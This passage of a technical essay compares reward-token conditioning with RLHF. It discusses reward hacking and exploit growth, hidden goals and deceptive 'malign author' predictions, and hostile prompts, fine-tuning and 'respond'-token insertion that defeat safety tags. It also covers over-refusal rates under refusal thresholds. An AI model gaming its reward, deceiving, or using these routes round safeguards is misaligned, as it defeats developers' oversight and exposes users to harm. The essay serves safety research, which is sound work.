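&\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p(\text{high} \mid x, y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \\
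&\quad= \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)\;p(\text{high} \mid x, y)}{\pi(y)} \\
&\quad= \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{p(\text{high} \mid x)\;p(y \mid x, \text{high})}{\pi(y)} \\
&\quad= \log p(\text{high} \mid x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \text{high})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The third line uses Bayes' rule. In the last line, the first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its minimum, zero, when π is the conditioned distribution. A penalised maximiser therefore does best by writing exactly what a perfect learner would write when asked for "high". In the example, it would give C 42% of the time, just like the model with the token.

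Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general version. For any reward r and penalty weight β, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even when the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty is what makes RLHF work, and that maximising is the wrong way to think about it. The result was already known in research on control, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out in restating the proof.

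Developers can fail by choosing a target that doesn't match what they want, or by training a model that doesn't reach the target. A flawed score is a failure of the first kind, so when conditioning and maximising share a target, they also share its exploits. Any advantage for conditioning has to come from how the methods differ in practice.

### Where the two methods part

The first difference is that RLHF normally uses the reward model's raw score as its reward, which has no upper limit, while conditioning uses a probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose every honest answer has the same score, an exploit scores one point more, and β is 0.1. RLHF then multiplies the exploit's probability, relative to the honest answers, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the exploit began as one answer in 1,000, it ends up as 96% of answers. A "top tenth" token treats an exploit like any other answer above the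 threshold, however high it scores.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest bringing RLHF closer to conditioning in this respect. Developers could ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. If that is impractical, they recommend at least bounding the reward, because this limits how far training can move the model.

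A second difference is that a KL penalty restrains the model only on average. When a perfect learner is asked for the top tenth, its KL divergence from the base distribution is log 10, or about 2.3. Exploits that began as one in 1,000 answers then make up at most 1%. A maximiser allowed the same divergence can raise them to about 43%, because it can use all of that divergence to make exploits more likely and leave the other answers in their original proportions.

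This weakness is worst when the score contains occasional enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. These models need to produce wildly overrated outputs only occasionally, so their KL divergence from the base model stays small. If the errors are light-tailed, so that huge ones are extremely rare, relaxing the KL penalty leads to better behaviour. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

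The equivalence also assumes a penalty of weight 1. A weaker penalty concentrates the target distribution more on high-scoring answers. Suppose the labeller always rates exploits as good and rates each honest answer as good a little under 10% of the time, so that a tenth of all answers get the token.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Exploits in the best distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as conditioning) | 1% |
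| 1/2 | 9% |
| 1/3 | 51% |
| 1/4 | 91% |

Explicit penalties may matter less in practice than this suggests, at least compared with stopping training early. Hubinger and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which models trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model at the same distance from the base distribution, but got no more true reward. The extra score therefore came from the reward model's errors.

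The methods differ more when training is imperfect. Conditional training minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, which heavily penalises the model for neglecting any kind of good answer but does less to stop it from writing things that nobody would write. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises strange text but can let the model lose most of its variety. Hubinger and colleagues use this difference to explain why models trained with RLHF often settle on one kind of answer.

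How much a model exploits a flawed score probably depends more on where the answers come from than on the direction of the divergence. Reinforcement learning makes the model try new answers, scores them and reinforces those that score well, so it acts as a search for the labeller's mistakes. Conditional training on a fixed collection of answers can teach only the labeller's mistakes in that collection, plus whatever the model generalises from them.

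Both methods rely on an imperfect base distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that a model trained to imitate people never becomes certain enough to rule out every odd behaviour, and a strong optimiser can exploit those that remain possible. It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which allows only behaviour it is confident people would show and otherwise asks a person for help. A reward token has a milder version of this problem. P(exploit) in the bound is the model's own rate of exploits, which may be higher than the rate among the people it imitates.

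### Repeated rounds

Conditioning loses much of its advantage when developers repeat it. Sam Marks examines this in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post about agents that keep training on their own attempts. Asking for a fixed reward makes such an agent a satisficer, which aims for a good enough result. Asking for the top 5% of rewards seen so far makes it a quantiliser, the version Marks prefers. In a third version, which resembles RLHF with a KL penalty, the preference for an attempt grows exponentially with its reward. This version makes Marks more nervous because it behaves much more like a maximiser.

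The quantiliser's target rises as its attempts improve, as in *Quark*. If each round trains only on the previous round's answers, asking for the top tenth three times amounts to asking once for the top thousandth. If one in 1,000 answers is an exploit at the start, the share of exploits can reach 1% after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three. Marks acknowledges that an agent trained for long enough could come to treat cheating as normal.

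One of Marks's remedies is to keep a fixed share of the original human data in the pool, for example half. This helps less than it seems to. Let p be the share of exploits in the original data, s the share of the pool that comes from the model's latest answers, and eₙ the share of exploits in those answers. If exploits always have the highest scores, the next round gives

$$e_{n+1} = \frac{(1-s)\,p + s\,e_n}{q}$$

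until this reaches 1. With half the pool from the original data and requests for the top tenth, exploits rise from 1% to 5.5%, 28% and then 100%, so the remedy buys only one extra round. The growth stops only if s is smaller than q. With 5% new answers, for instance, exploits level off at 1.9%, but the model also learns very little from its own attempts.

Marks also hopes that bad behaviour will appear gradually, so that people can notice it and penalise it. In this calculation, they would have about two rounds to do this. Their corrections would have to change the score itself, because the labeller's mistake drives the growth.

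### Evidence of gaming

Few experiments can settle whether conditioning exploits a flawed score less than maximising does. Many grade both methods with the same scorer that provided the training labels, so an exploit looks like a success. Lu and colleagues also used human raters when they compared *Quark* with PPO. The toxicity classifier gave *Quark*'s text better scores, but the raters saw no difference. This result doesn't suggest that conditioning exploits the score less, though there may be few ways to exploit a toxicity score.

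Conditioned models exploit their judges in at least some cases. The clearest example is Luo and colleagues' experiment, where answers kept getting shorter over repeated rounds, as the calculation predicts. SteerLM's long answers, which suited its GPT-4 judge, may be another.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes better tests. One would use a quantiliser to repeat a well-known experiment in which a model learned to summarise by maximising the score from a fixed reward model. In the original experiment, with enough training, the score kept rising while people came to dislike the summaries. The repeat would show whether this happens later or more gradually. Another test would measure how long each kind of agent takes to find a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that gives unlimited points.

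### Whether a model asked for reward wants reward

Ross Nordby, who proposed metatokens, thinks the difference between conditioning and maximising matters more inside the model than in its outputs. In his view, a model can predict what high-scoring text looks like without valuing high scores, just as a model can predict a chess player's moves without wanting to win.

Nordby calls a system goal-agnostic if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input. This condition is too weak on its own. He imagines a machine with a switch that makes it do nothing in one position and cause as much harm as it can in the other. No single preference holds in both positions, but the machine is still dangerous. Nordby therefore also requires a negligible chance that the system acts as a dangerous optimiser by default. His main candidates are language models trained only to predict,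 because their training text comes from many authors with such varied aims that hardly any preference could hold for all of them.

His argument rests on how prediction training works. Suppose the next word is "yes" 60% of the time, and a model raises this to 70% because "yes" makes some later reward more likely. Its average loss on that word goes up by

$$0.6\,\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

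The training text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so skewing a prediction towards a goal increases the loss on that token without reducing the loss on later ones. Training therefore discourages such predictions. Adding a reward token to the input doesn't change this, since the loss function stays the same. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training reinforces outputs that lead to later reward.

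The argument is weaker when a model trains on its own text, because its predictions then affect what it sees later. Nordby gives the example of a model that gets a high reward label whenever it predicts its own text correctly. It could fill its training data with endless repetitions of one phrase, because that is easy to predict. He considers such a model useless but still goal-agnostic, and he worries more that self-generated data could lead a model to behave deceptively.

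He proposes several ways to check whether a model is goal-agnostic:

- Let the model continue many texts, and measure whether the continuations achieve some goal more often than the real ones do.
- Compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the correct ones, or with those of the base model, and see whether the differences favour tokens that help towards a goal. A second network, trained to estimate how much each token helps, would supply the comparison.
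- Train a detector on models that developers have deliberately given goals, then train another model to pursue a goal while fooling the detector. If it succeeds, biases small enough to hide in the noise can still be dangerous.

Nobody can test for every possible goal, so finding no hidden goals in a model wouldn't prove much. Nordby says that result wouldn't surprise him in small predictive models, but that finding a hidden goal in one would alarm him.

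The first check would be easy to run with reward tokens. In the example with answers A, B and C, people like 30% of the answers that a perfect learner writes when given the token "bad". If they liked 45% of a real model's answers under that token, something would be pushing the model towards reward even when the input specifies the opposite. Zhong and colleagues' agents would probably fail this check, because their reinforcement learning stage also rewards success under the low-reward token.

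One critic of Nordby's view replied that developers know whether they trained a model for prediction or for reward, but they don't know what the model is optimising. This seems right, and it is why the tests matter more than the argument. The calculation above shows that training discourages a bias on text like the training text, but it doesn't show what the model will do elsewhere, for example when someone asks for a score that no training text received.

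### Predicting a dangerous author

Even a perfect predictor with no goals can produce harmful text if it predicts a harmful author. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main danger of conditioning. They compare it to guessing who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the player would have been a brilliant human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. If developers ask for work better than any person could produce, the model may infer that an AI wrote it and predict what such an AI would write. If the model assigns a high probability to powerful AIs being malign, it may imitate a malign one.

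Their early example came from GPT-3.5, which wrote an ordinary article about the future of AI and ended by stating that an AI writer had written it.

The bound on exploits also applies to the probability that a malign AI wrote the answer. Suppose the model assigns this a probability of one in 10,000. A request for the best tenth of answers raises it to at most one in 1,000, but a request that only one answer in 10,000 satisfies can raise it to certainty. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that requesting a full solution to AI alignment within a year is dangerous if the model assigns a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written such a text than to human researchers having written it.

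Developers can try to rule out such authors by adding conditions, such as a disaster having destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But they can only condition on what a text would show, not on facts about the world, and a clever enough AI could fake the evidence. Further conditions about the future therefore can't reduce the probability of such an author below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing.

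Nordby accepts that a predicted agent can do harm whatever the model values. He compares the model to the laws of physics, which have no wish to kill anyone but still govern what a murderer does. He sees two benefits in keeping the goals out of the model. Harm then requires someone to ask for the wrong thing, instead of arising by default, and the model has no reason to hide its internal workings from researchers inspecting them. Neither benefit protects a person who asks for the wrong thing and trusts the answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can go badly even if the model isn't superhuman, since a human expert doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence would also give bad advice.

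The choice of target score therefore affects safety. Hubinger and colleagues like Decision Transformer because developers can use it as a quantiliser and ask for exactly the level of reward they need, whereas ordinary RLHF only pushes towards higher reward. But a careless user can also ask for a reward far above any the model has seen. Hubinger and colleagues consider the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when it is used this way.

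## Whether the steering survives adversarial prompts and further training

A score token is a small part of a model's input, and the surrounding text can counteract its effect. Later training can also unintentionally weaken that effect. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with tags for harmful text or particular concepts and less often with "good" and "bad" tokens.

### How a prompt can outweigh the token

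Even a perfect learner can stop following a label, because labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose good and bad texts are equally common and the labeller makes a mistake 1% of the time. After a "good" label, the odds that the text is good are 99 to 1. Now suppose a hostile prompt follows, and each of its sentences is twice as likely to occur in a bad text as in a good one. Each sentence halves the odds, so after n sentences they are

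$$\frac{P(\text{good text})}{P(\text{bad text})} = \frac{99}{2^n}$$

After seven sentences, the model should expect bad text despite the label. If the labeller were wrong only once in 10,000 texts, it would take 14 sentences, so cutting the error rate a hundredfold only doubles the length of the prompt needed. This may be why a list of email addresses could outweigh the "good" token in Korbak's experiments.

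Castillo and colleagues designed their model to avoid this. The model receives the wanted features through a channel that the text can't alter, and it gets a new set about every 256 tokens. The researchers also joined pieces of different documents in the training data. This made the preceding text a poorer guide to what came next, so the model had to rely more on the features.

They tested the model by asking for a concept and adding text meant to keep that concept out of the answer. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed and revised this text. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write it. The table compares their model with the two versions of Pythia they trained on the same steered conversations.

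| How the model receives the request | Concept score kept after the first attack | Concepts removed by the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, features fitted from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Separate channel, features found from one sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, concept in words in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of features and levels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

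Two stronger models that lacked this training and were steered with a plain prompt did much worse, keeping 26% and 19% of their concept scores under the first attack. When attackers could optimise the numerical input directly, the separate channel kept 81% of its score in the main test, and the two Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%.

These results support using a protected channel with early training, but they don't show how much each contributes, because no comparison model received the same features through its ordinary text input during pretraining. Attacks that changed the network's internal activity weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods, so the channel gave little protection against them. If nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text, so a hostile prompt might influence them. Castillo and colleagues didn't test whether the steering survives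 further training.

### Tagging harmful text from the start

*Safety Pretraining* tests whether the steering survives further training. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models learned a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content". A program inserted the tag at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. The models therefore learned to predict the tag whenever the text so far looked harmful.

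Developers don't put this tag in the input. They use its probability to choose among possible answers:

1. The program keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It drops the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most likely of the remaining answers and repeats the process.

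Dearnaley had proposed monitoring a tag's probability as a warning, whereas this search acts on that probability at every token. But the search only compares candidates with each other, so it still keeps some of them even if all are harmful.

After instruction tuning that included safety examples, all the models seemed about equally safe. The researchers then trained them on GSM8K, a set of harmless arithmetic problems, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

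| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag and the search | about 8% |
| Standard pretraining, with the tag added only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

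*Safety Pretraining* uses the difference between 8% and 30% to argue that tags have to come early. But the model with late tags had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Those changes alone reduced the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so they probably explain much of the difference.

A fairer comparison is how much the tags reduced each model's rate. Late tags reduced it by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while early tags with the search reduced it by more than half, from 20.0% to about 8%. This still favours early tags, although the two models started from different rates. The model with early tags also saw some tagged examples again during instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that a tag learned in pretraining lasts without further tagged examples.

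In January 2026, much of the same group published *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe text first, and introduced the tags and rewritten data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With the search, the models that had tags from the start were the safest, both before and after arithmetic training. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% often worked better, and starting after 20% was best once the models had been through arithmetic training.

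The ranking of starting points changed under attack. When a program optimised hostile prompts against each model, generating text with the search worked much better in models that had started at 20% or 60% than in those that had started at 0% or never. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference to these attacks. Korbak and colleagues had found that earlier labels were better, but here the best starting point depended on how the model generated text and who was using it. An earlier start also meant more rewritten data, though Sam and colleagues point out that more rewritten data did not consistently make models safer.

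### Tags learned in fine-tuning

Developers can add a tag to a finished model with far less compute. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on responses that began with either a "refuse" or a "respond" token, so the model learned to predict one of these tokens before answering. Developers can then have the model refuse whenever the probability of "refuse" is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.1.

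The threshold controls how cautious the model is, but with a single token it affects every kind of request. Setting it to 0.1 raised the rate of unnecessary refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for five kinds of refusal let the researchers be more selective. They raised refusals of unclear questions from 86% to 94%, and of requests that treat the model as a person from 85% to 90%, while unnecessary refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

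The token didn't fully determine the answer. The judge model classified 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with "refuse" as compliant, and 46 of the 323 that began with "respond" as refusals. Many of those 29 opened with a disclaimer and then gave useful information, which was often appropriate. Jain and colleagues assumed that users weren't hostile, so these figures don't measure how well the tokens would work under attack.

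Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three models to produce a "red flag" token at any point in a harmful answer, so that the company running the model could block it. The models flagged nearly all harmful answers when attackers supplied the beginning of the answer or asked for many samples. The token was less reliable against attackers with access to the model's internals, who suppressed it in two of the three models.

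They also tried an attack in which a customer fine-tunes the model on about 100 harmful examples. They had stored the flag training as a small set of weight changes, and adding these to the model again after the attack restored much of the protection but caused some false alarms. A version trained to produce the flag only at the start of an answer recovered much less well. This method repairs the model after hostile training, so it doesn't show that the flag survives such training unaided.

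*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) suggests why such repairs can work. Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then complied with more than 96% of harmful requests on one test. Yet simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so the models still had the information even though they no longer acted on it. A warning tag might therefore outlast the refusals if its probability still depended on that information. The study didn't involve tags, so this is untested.

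### Ordinary documents in place of tags

Developers can also put a goal into pretraining without a tag. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and choose a good one. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the model on questions that offered two actions, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself.

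| Training text | Bad choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The researchers had written the documents around these same questions, which could have made the test too easy. But bad choices still fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions, for which they had written no documents.

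The effect also lasted through ordinary post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. The timing of the documents mattered less than timing did in the tag experiments. Without the system prompt, the post-trained model made bad choices 13.2% of the time if the documents had been present throughout training and 15.2% if they had appeared only in a final billion tokens. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

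Tice and colleagues report that the effect survived further harmless training. The effect did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Models in their test only chose between two actions, so the percentages aren't comparable with the success rates in *Safety Pretraining*.

This method changes the model's default behaviour, so it needs no token that someone could change to reverse the goal. However, developers can't turn the effect up for one user and down for another.

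The researchers tried a version with a special token. They trained a model on stories about a virtuous character whose name was that token, then told the model to act as the character. This model made fewer bad choices than the unmodified model but many more than the model trained on the ordinary documents. The comparison is weak evidence about the token's effect, because the stories were set in less serious situations and the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from that model's training text.

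### The low-score behaviour stays in the model

Conditional training teaches a model to write bad text as well as good, and a token that can reduce bad behaviour can also bring it out. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the labeller marks 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones as "bad". By the conditioning rule,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.01\%$$

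$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\%$$

The "good" token makes harm a tenth as common as with no token, but the "bad" token makes it more than 80 times as common.

Experiments have measured how models respond to the signal for some kinds of bad behaviour. Luo's model got far fewer maths problems right under an unfavourable critique than under a favourable one. The red flag method is designed to retain the harmful behaviour. A penalty in training keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written, so someone who can ignore the flag still gets the harmful answer. *Safety Pretraining* measured what happens when the search avoids its tag, but not what the model writes when someone inserts the tag.

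There is some reason to accept this drawback. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unmodified text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first, but after post-training it made fewer bad choices than the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But removing discussion of AI also reduced bad choices in their experiment, so the effect of removing text seems to depend on what is removed.

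Who can set the token therefore matters. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a user could avoid a refusal by placing the "respond" token in the input, and they recommend that companies block this. A company can do so for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it has published. Control of the token matters even more with Castillo's protected channel, because the features that resist a hostile prompt would presumably also resist a written instruction to behave well. Nobody has yet tested how well the channel withstands misuse by whoever controls it.

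### Text without a token

If the input contains no token, a perfect learner writes a mixture of its good and bad text:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{good}) + p(\text{bad} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

The proportions of the mixture depend on the prompt x, so without a token, the prompt alone determines how much bad text the model writes.

Gao's models and Prabhumoye's smaller ones both did worse when the prompt had no label. Leaving some training text unlabelled helps, but it doesn't make the model produce good text by default. Developers can add the token to every input automatically, or have the model predict its own labels and block the bad labels.

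### Fading over long outputs

The evidence on whether a token's influence fades over a long output is indirect. The calculation about hostile prompts also applies to the model's own text. If a model with a "good" label at the start writes a few bad sentences by chance, those sentences become evidence that the label was wrong, which makes more bad sentences likelier.

The most relevant test of conversation length comes from the red flag experiments. The researchers put harmful requests at the end of harmless conversations and found that the model remained just as likely to produce the flag in contexts approaching 2,000 tokens, although it had trained only on single exchanges. This shows that the model can still recognise harmful text late in a conversation, but not that a token at the beginning would still influence what the model writes there. Also, 2,000 tokens is only a few pages of text.

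A response can begin safely and still become harmful. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which one of their models, after harmful fine-tuning, had at least a 0.9 probability of starting with a refusal. In 22 cases, the answer still turned harmful. Their remedy is to train the model on complete refusals as well as on the first token. The test didn't involve a reward token, and the failure may be less common in a model that hasn't been deliberately damaged.

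Korbak and colleagues used a single "good" token to steer whole texts in two of their tasks, but the texts were short. Castillo and colleagues avoid fading by renewing the features for each segment, and the search in *Safety Pretraining* avoids it by checking the tag at every token. To measure fading directly, researchers could start some long outputs with "good" and others with "bad", then score each page. If the two sets of scores moved closer together in later pages, the token would be losing its influence.
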